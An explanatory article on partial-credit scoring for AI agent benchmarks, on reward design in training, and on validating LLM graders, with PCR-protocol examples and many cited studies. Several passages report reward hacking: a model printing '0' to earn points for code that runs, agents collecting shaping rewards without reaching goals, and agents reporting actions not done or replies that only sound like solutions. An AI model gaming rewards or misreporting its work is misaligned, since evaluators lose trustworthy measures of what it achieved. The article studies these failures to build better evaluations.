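A rubric tree combines scores at every branch. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit presentations, describes a rule from the earlier benchmark Mind2Web 2 that gives a branch zero if any critical item in it scores zero. The rule often gave no credit to attempts that had made meaningful progress, so *PPT-Eval* replaced it with a softer one.

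Partial credit can be calculated in several ways. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of web agents, divides tasks into checkpoints that contain smaller checks, and reports three partial scores alongside full success. Suppose one checkpoint has a single check, which passes, and another has nine checks, of which six pass. The three scores are then 50% for checkpoints completed, 83% for average completion per checkpoint, and 70% for checks passed. All three are correct, so a report has to state which one it uses.

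### Why partial credit is not a probability of success

If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all the steps work in 70% of runs when there are seven steps and in 36% when there are 20 (0.95²⁰). The average step score is 0.95 in both cases.

In practice, failures are rarely independent, so even the number of steps and the average aren't enough to calculate the success rate. If there are n equally weighted steps, each marked 0 or 1, and the average score is m, the share of runs in which every step works lies between

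1 − n(1 − m) and m

with zero as the lowest possible value. The upper limit applies when failures all fall in the same runs, and the lower one when they are spread over as many runs as possible. For an average of 0.95, success could be anywhere from 65% to 95% with seven steps, and from 0% to 95% with 20. In the worst case, every 20-step run fails at exactly one step.

*Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* examined the treatment of patients with long-term conditions in general practice. Patients with diabetes received each recommended item of care 82.9% to 98.5% of the time, but only 58.4% of them received every item.

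The same uncertainty allows two models to swap places. Suppose each model writes ten PCR protocols:

- Model X writes six complete protocols and four that stop after mixing the reaction.
- Model Y writes two complete protocols and eight that leave out only the imaging.

| Model | Mean step score | Complete protocols |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.66 | 60% |
| Y | 0.89 | 20% |

X is the better choice for a laboratory that wants a protocol it can use today. A developer might prefer to work on Y, since teaching it to finish with an image would fix all of its failures.

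### Cases where the rule changed the result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 77 participants had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together represent a demanding virology workflow.

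In the study by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the language model group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. But the language model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate and final steps that the researchers tracked. Readers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the models helped, depending on which of these results they saw.

Neither conclusion is well supported, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

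The step results are also weaker than "21 of 22" suggests, because the steps within a task follow one another. Someone who gets past an early obstacle can add to their group's lead at several later steps. Hong and colleagues' statistical model avoids this by using how far each participant got in each task. It estimates a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to language models increased progress. This is moderate evidence that the models of mid-2025 helped novices get further. It is unclear from the trial whether they helped more people finish, and newer models may have a different effect.

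Partial credit is also useful when agents rarely finish. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) scores agents in security exercises by counting the checkpoints they reach, because many runs make measurable progress without completing the exercise. Each exercise has one solution path, so the count also gives a good idea of where a run stopped. In a procedure with separate branches, two runs with the same count could have stopped in different places.

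*TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, combines progress and completion in one formula, where the square bracket again equals 1 or 0:

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × [task fully completed]

If each of the seven PCR steps were worth one point, ABCDEF would score 0.43, and adding the image would raise the score to 1.00. The formula strongly rewards finishing, but a model could also average 0.43 by completing 43% of its tasks and making no progress on the rest.

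Readers can separate task completion from partial credit if the benchmark also publishes the completion rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the reported results, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Since the score averages the completion rate and the share of points earned, the model must have earned 48.3% of the points on average (2 × 39.3 − 30.3). That works out to about 26% on the tasks it didn't complete, so most of its failures were not near-misses.

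Coding agents can show the opposite pattern. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) examined failed runs by Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing software. The median failed run still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature.

### When the score becomes a training target

Partial credit can help a model learn from attempts that all fail. In the method that Mehta and colleagues use, the model attempts each task eight times and learns from the differences between the scores. If each attempt has a probability q of success, the chance that a pass/fail score gives all eight the same result is

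q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

That is 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05, so the model often has nothing to learn from on the hardest tasks. Mehta and colleagues therefore reward partial progress. They use the same rule as SWE-EVO's Fix Rate, so the model can't earn points for a new feature by damaging an old one.

The trained model improved on all six benchmarks, including a rise from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. The study included only one training run, so its results don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the tasks.

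Training with partial credit can also make a model less likely to solve the whole problem. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write programs in Lua. A correct program earned 1 point, and in one experiment, a program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. The model began to write programs that ignored the problem and printed something like "0". On held-out problems, it solved 13.3% and 15.6% in two runs with the partial reward, compared with 24.8% without it.

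Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, code that runs but gives a wrong answer earns 0.2, and a crash earns 0. If an honest attempt solves the problem 15% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, and otherwise crashes, its average reward is 0.19. That is slightly less than the 0.2 available for printing "0" every time.

Partial credit can also lead a model to learn the easy part of a task and neglect the hard part. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. They also cite evidence that partial credit helps early in training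 if the model almost never produces a fully correct answer, and that training should then switch to a pass/fail reward.

These results help explain why partial credit works in some projects and not in others. WEAVE's combined reward, GEAR's soft gate and How2Everything's pass/fail judge all improved their models, but each project started with a different mix of tasks and model abilities.

Designers have tried several ways to make easy points less attractive. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests a program passes before its first failure, so passing one of seven tests earns 0.02 instead of 0.14, and passing six earns 0.73 instead of 0.86. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research that identified adding up step rewards as a main cause of gaming. Valuing a step by the lowest reward still to come, instead of the sum, greatly reduced gaming. Under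 this rule, easy steps can't make up for a bad one later.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Rewards for intermediate steps can be especially harmful if the model can collect them repeatedly. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

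Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, which can represent how much progress has been made. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Progress earns a bonus, and undoing it costs the same amount, apart from the discount. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which strategies are best. They also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best strategy in some tasks, unless the designer knows more about the task. When there is no discount (γ = 1), the potential must be zero once the run ends.

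Suppose the task is to mix a PCR reaction and then run the thermal cycler, with an undiscounted reward of 1 for finishing both. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 while a fresh mixture is ready, and 0 at the end. The table compares rewards based on this potential with a simple bonus of 0.5 every time the agent mixes a reaction.

| What the agent does | Total with simple bonus | Total with potential |
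|---|---|---|
| Mixes, then runs the cycler | 1.5 | 1 |
| Mixes, then stops | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixes four times, discarding the first three, then stops | 2.0 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, an agent earns more by wasting three mixtures than by finishing. With the potential, it gains 0.5 for each mixture and loses it when it discards the mixture or stops. Giving the simple bonus only once would prevent the repetition, but an agent that mixed and stopped would still earn more than one that did nothing, although neither achieved anything.

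The potential affects when the agent receives reward, but each run's total still equals the original reward, apart from a constant, so the potential can't serve as a partial score in a report. It can help only a training method that uses the rewards for individual steps. If the method uses only each run's total, eight failed attempts would still have equal totals. The theorem guarantees only that the original goal is preserved, so if the final test accepts broken work, producing broken work may still be the best strategy.

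Recent work shows why the condition still matters. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds, without requiring the potential form. One frequent fault was "reward flooding", where the agent collected a lot of reward but rarely reached the goal. In one world, success averaged 64% with no extra reward and 38% with the model's first attempt, though results varied widely between runs.

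Extra rewards can still help in a harder world, where the agent had to find a key and open a door. Success rose from 2.3% without them to 97.6% with rewards that the language model had revised using results from short trial runs. But when the model got equally detailed instructions for its first attempt, revising no longer had a statistically clear advantage. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers either use the potential form for rewards written by language models or explain why they need something else. *HarnessMDP* (2026) avoids the issue by rewarding only the final result.

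Developers should track the rate of full success separately from the reward during training, whichever reward they choose. Wang and colleagues flag a reward for review when its average exceeds 0.5 but fewer than 20% of runs succeed. *Agnostics* reports a similar warning sign, in which points for wrong programs rose faster than points for correct ones.

### What to report together

A report should give at least full success, a gated partial score, the place of the first failure, and the uncertainty. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work across several websites, already reports partial completion beside the share of tasks with a perfect score. For the two models that wrote ten PCR protocols each, a fuller report would look like this:

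| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Full success (95% confidence interval) | 60% (31% to 83%) | 20% (6% to 51%) |
| Gated partial score, all protocols | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Gated partial score, failed protocols only | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| First failure | Thermal cycler, 4 of 4 | Imaging, 8 of 8 |

The score for failed protocols shows that X's failures come early and Y's come late, and the last row shows what to fix. The intervals overlap, so ten protocols aren't enough to be confident that X succeeds more often. An interval for the partial score should treat each protocol, not each step, as one observation. Steps in the same protocol tend to succeed or fail together, so counting ten protocols of seven steps as 70 independent results could make the interval up to 2.6 times too narrow.

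*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first requires an agent's milestones to be present and in order, partly to prevent gaming. It then judges each stage separately and looks for the first error.

They compared these stage-by-stage scores with scores for whole runs on SWE-bench Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last of four models on the whole-run score but second on the stage-by-stage score. However, its whole-run score was 63.6 ± 8.9, and the second-place model on that score was only 2.5 points ahead. The change in rank could therefore be due to chance, which readers could not tell from a table of scores without margins.

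## Testing the grader before relying on it

A margin of error accounts for chance, but not for a grader's consistent mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects every protocol that runs a gel early, testing it on more protocols won't correct the error. To find such faults, the evaluator has to run the grader first on outputs whose correct verdicts are known.

### Building the test set

The test set should start with outputs that work, including valid reorderings and different but sound methods. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows the risk of leaving these out. In its simulated customer-support desk, the 100 correct runs all followed one script, and a rule that required a fixed sequence of tool calls flagged none of them. When a language model handled 60 cases in its own way, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the study's main checker passed. Some of the 27 may contain faults that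 the checker can't detect. But the scripted runs couldn't have revealed a false reject, because they all used the required sequence.

The faulty outputs should each differ from a working one by a single change. For the PCR example, the set could look like this:

| Test output | Correct verdict | Grader fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDEFG, the reference | Pass | Rejects ordinary sound work |
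| CABDEFG, gel cast first | Pass | Requires an order that doesn't matter |
| Plain gel, stained after the run | Pass | Accepts only one method |
| ABCEDFG, dye added after loading | Fail | Ignores order |
| ACDEFG, no thermal cycler | Fail | Lets later steps make up for an earlier one |
| ABCDEF, no image | Fail | Treats nearly finished as finished |
| One heating cycle instead of 30 | Fail | Checks actions but not amounts |
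| Wells flushed after loading | Fail | Ignores extra steps |
| Empty output | Fail | Passes by default |
| The names of the seven steps, with no instructions | Fail | Rewards keywords |

Testing the grader on an empty output takes seconds, and on τ-bench this test would have shown that an agent can pass more than a third of the airline tasks by doing nothing. Other faults to plant can come from existing projects, such as the altered protocols that Li and colleagues made for LabCompiler and the step errors that Shao and colleagues used to test BioPRM.

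A grader that gives partial scores should score each faulty output lower than the original it was made from. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) applies this test to the work of AI research agents, with one planted fault per pair. The best of 14 judges gave the original a higher score in 54.5% of pairs with a tool-use fault and 47.5% of pairs with a fault in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a judge that gave most outputs the same score did badly.

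The variants need checking too. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) ask whether each variant's planned change matters to what the grader measures, whether the edited text contains that change, and whether the expected verdict follows in that case. For example, deleting the dye step doesn't ruin a protocol that uses a dense PCR mix.

Models asked to edit test cases often fail to make the intended change. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed the check, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically varies an output's layout, wording and length, which is useful for harmless edits. When a model edited 16 agent runs to make them break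 a rule, people had to correct 14 of them.

### Counting errors by type of fault

The two basic measures are

false accept rate = faulty outputs passed ÷ all faulty outputs

false reject rate = sound outputs failed ÷ all sound outputs

Both need a separate figure for each type of output, because an overall rate can hide a complete failure on one type. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in correct runs by agents and scripts working with simulated patient records. The table shows the share of faults that three graders detected, overall and for five of the eight fault types.

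| Fault | Runs | Benchmark's own grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

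The benchmark's own grader caught the most faults overall (91%), but it passed every run in which the agent ordered treatment without the required laboratory check. The 91% depends on how common each type of fault was in the test. If half of the faults had been skipped checks, the grader would have caught only 50%.

Rejecting a run when either the checker or most of the judges objected caught 97% of the faults. This is promising, but the study can't show how many correct runs the combination would reject in practice, because every run Ghafouri treated as correct had already passed the checker.

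A high detection rate also means little if the grader objects to everything. In Mohammadi's study, a small judge flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs and all 100 correct ones. Both studies therefore compare each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A perfect judge has a discrimination score of 1, and one that can't tell correct runs from incorrect ones scores 0. The score depends heavily on what the judge can see. When Ghafouri showed the judges only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and their discrimination was about zero. When the judges saw the whole run, they flagged 6% of the correct runs and their discrimination was 0.75. An evaluator should therefore test a judge with exactly the information it will have in use.

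Omissions can be especially hard to detect. Fox and colleagues measured how often judges scored a flawed note below its correct version, where chance is 0.50. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Ghafouri's judges did much better on skipped laboratory checks, possibly because the order that depended on the check was still in the record. A missing first step may therefore be easier to spot than a missing last step, which no later step depends on. In the clinical notes, the judge detected omissions better when it first listed the facts that should be there and then looked for each one, but it still found at most 37% of the notes with omissions.

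### Agreement with experts

Graders often have to be compared with experts because nobody can try out every output. Suppose an expert and a grader both judge 100 protocols:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Grader fails | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 protocols, which sounds good. But a grader that passed everything would also agree with this expert 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

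kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expected agreement comes from the totals. Two people who passed 84% and 80% of protocols at random would both pass 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2% of them and both fail 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2%, so they would agree on 70.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704) = 0.32, compared with 0 for the grader that passes everything.

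Kappa doesn't show which way the grader errs. This grader passes 12 of the 20 faulty protocols, a false accept rate of 60%, and fails 8 of the 80 sound ones, a false reject rate of 10%. Kappa also becomes unstable when one verdict is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a judge had a kappa of 0.85 with people on one kind of violation by coding agents and −0.01 on another. Agents rarely committed the second kind, so a few disagreements brought kappa down to about zero. A test set with plenty of faulty outputs avoids this instability.

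A grader's agreement with experts should be compared with how well the experts agree with one another on the same outputs. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades university entrance exam answers, a judge had kappas of 0.69 and 0.64 with two reviewers, whose kappa with each other was 0.82. The gap was smaller in *DeepSurvey* (2026), where agreement was 0.65 between the judge and experts and 0.70 between experts. The experts should record their verdicts before they see the grader's, because annotators of the Universal Verifier's runs often changed their minds after reading its reasoning.

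If the experts disagree with one another, the instructions may need work before the grader does. When Fox and colleagues had models grade how serious each missing fact was, the two models' kappa was only 0.18. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric.

### How many outputs to test

A grader that accepts none of 50 faulty outputs may still have a false accept rate of about 6%. If its true rate is p, the chance that it accepts none of n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

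p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Faulty outputs tested, none accepted | Highest plausible false accept rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When a sample of more than 30 contains no false accepts, 3 ÷ n closely approximates the limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation for drug trials in which nobody had a side effect. A single false accept among the 50 would raise the limit to 9.1%.

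These limits apply to each fault type separately. To bring the limit down to 6% for all five kinds of faulty protocol in the PCR table, the set needs 50 of each, or 250 in total. They should come from many different procedures, because we learn little more from 50 versions of one mistake than from a single version. In Mohammadi's study, 50 runs ended with an invented promise to the customer, but the promise was always one of the same four sentences. One judge caught one of these sentences all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined. Its overall rate of 18% mostly reflects how often the sentence it always caught appeared.

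The number of correct runs in the test matters just as much. The same judge flagged none of Mohammadi's 100 correct runs, but its false reject rate could still be as high as 3.6% under a slightly stricter convention. If 5% of runs in real use were faulty, the share of this judge's objections that were justified could be between 55% and 100%.

### How reliable judges are on single criteria

A verdict on a whole output depends on many smaller verdicts, and two studies from 2026 measured these smaller verdicts directly. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether a response meets one criterion. The researchers first had four models mark whole checklists, and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then marked the remaining criteria one at a time. Criteria on which they now agreed became the Easy set. The others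 went into the Hard set if two further models agreed on the answer.

GPT-4o, long a common choice of judge, scored 84.4% on the Easy set and 56.0% on the Hard set, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the Hard set with 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that had supplied the answers. Gemini 3 Pro followed with 83.0%. People agreed with only 85% of a sample of the benchmark's answers, so small differences near the top are not very informative. The benchmark also leaves out undisputed criteria, so its scores are little evidence of how well a model judges those.

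GPT-4o was right on 61.3% of the criteria that concern order and gpt-oss-120b on 94.7%, so judges vary a lot in how well they check a sequence. These criteria come from general writing instructions, and checking whether items appear in a requested order is probably easier than working out whether a laboratory procedure would work with its steps reordered.

GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged criteria one at a time and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once. The benchmark probably exaggerates this gap, because it includes only criteria that had caused disagreement in whole checklists.

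Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, found no such advantage for very small batches. Their grader, Gandalf, did slightly better with 16 criteria per session than with 4 or 64, and batches of 4 cost 2.8 times as much as batches of 16.

The main test covers 24 investment-banking tasks in which agents produced spreadsheets, presentations and other files. Two bankers independently judged each of 2,464 criteria, agreeing with a kappa of 0.82, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The table shows how often four automatic graders gave the wrong verdict.

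| What the criterion checks | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated value is correct | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| The required parts are present | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| Dates and periods are in sequence | 7.0% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Values match across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Visual presentation | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
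| All nine types | 9.2% | 10.3% | 18.5% | 11.1% |

AutoRubric's error rate ranged from about 6% on literal data to 17% on visual presentation. It reads the record of the agent's actions without opening the files, so it can't check how a page looks. The bankers disagreed with each other on 7.9% of the criteria. If the reviewer sided with one of them each time and changed nothing else, the average banker was wrong about 4% of the time, less than half as often as the best automatic grader.

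The row on matching values is the most relevant to procedures. Every grader had trouble matching values, including Gandalf, which could open all the files. A PCR rubric needs similar criteria, such as "the number of samples loaded matches the number of tubes mixed". If a judge is wrong about 14% of such criteria, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right in a set of three only 64% of the time. With an error rate of 6%, that rises to 83%.

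One remedy is to have the judge copy out the value from each step and let a program compare them. If copying each value has the same 5.9% error rate as checking a stated value, this would reduce AutoRubric's error rate only from 14% to about 11%. But a person could then check two copied numbers in seconds instead of searching the whole protocol to check the verdict. Criteria that link steps should also have their own row in the test results, since good results on simple criteria can hide poor ones in an overall average.

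### Finding the cause of a wrong score

A wrong score can come from the pairing of steps, the wording of a criterion, the judge, the dependency graph or the rule that combines the marks. Checking them in that order is best, because a mistake in one affects everything after it.

Suppose a gated grader gives the harmless reordering, CABDEFG, a score of 0.43 instead of 1.00. The step marks show credit for A, B and D and none for C, E, F and G. Since E depends on C, and F and G depend on E, the only mark that needs explaining is the one for C, casting the gel. The evaluator can find the cause in four checks:

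1. Find the sentence that the program paired with C. If there is none, or it describes another step, the pairing is at fault.
2. If the sentence is right but the judge marked C as unmet, read the criterion. "Casts the gel after the PCR" is a bad criterion, and the judge applied it correctly. If the wording is just "casts a gel", the judge made the mistake.
3. If the judge marked C as met, look for arrows into C. A needless arrow from B to C would remove its credit, because the gel comes first in this protocol.
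4. If the graph has no arrow into C, calculate the score by hand. A different result means that the program combines the marks wrongly.

In this case, the judge marks all seven steps as met, but the graph contains the arrow B → C. No expert can give a reason for the arrow, so the evaluator deletes it and the score rises to 1.00. The reference protocol already scored 1.00 because it happens to cast the gel after the PCR, so a test set without valid reorderings would not have revealed the fault.

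After any repair, the evaluator should run the whole test set again. Turning off the order check would also have raised CABDEFG to 1.00, but it would have raised the fatal reordering, ABCEDFG, from 0.57 to 1.00.

Repeatedly fixing the grader can also overfit it to the test set. Holding back some outputs until the end gives a fairer estimate of how it will do on new ones.

### When to repeat the tests

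Changing the judge model can change the results even if the instructions stay the same. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same responses, each marking the whole checklist at once without written reasoning. Average scores ranged from 55% to 80%, depending on the judge. When the judges explained their verdicts and marked one criterion at a time, the range narrowed to 62% to 74%.

A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. On banking tasks, Dücker and colleagues found that Gandalf identified unmet criteria with an F1 score of 0.892 using GPT-5.4 and 0.849 using the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. In an essay-marking test in *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agreed with people less than the smaller GPT-4o mini did when both used the same simple prompt. Their weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement, were 0.35 and 0.43. A fixed checklist that required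 quotations as evidence raised both to more than 0.7.

Changing the software that runs a model can change a judge's verdicts, even with the same model and prompt. When Mohammadi switched to a newer version of that software and reran a judge that saw only the agent's final reply, the judge repeated its verdict on only 289 of 400 runs. A judge that checked every step repeated its verdict on 392. The evaluator should therefore record the software version with the results, along with the model and the prompt.

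The tests also need repeating when the systems being graded change. On a second set of tasks, involving calendars, messages and bookings, Archipelago's error rate rose from 10.3% to 21.8%, while AutoRubric's fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Someone who chose the grader with the lower error rate on the banking tasks would have picked the worse one for the second set.

New systems can also fail in ways the planted errors don't cover. One of Mohammadi's judges caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which an agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 cases in which a real agent did so. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a solution. No planted case followed this pattern. When a new system arrives, experts should label a sample of its outputs, and the evaluator should add these to the test set, along with any wrong verdicts that people later find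 in use.
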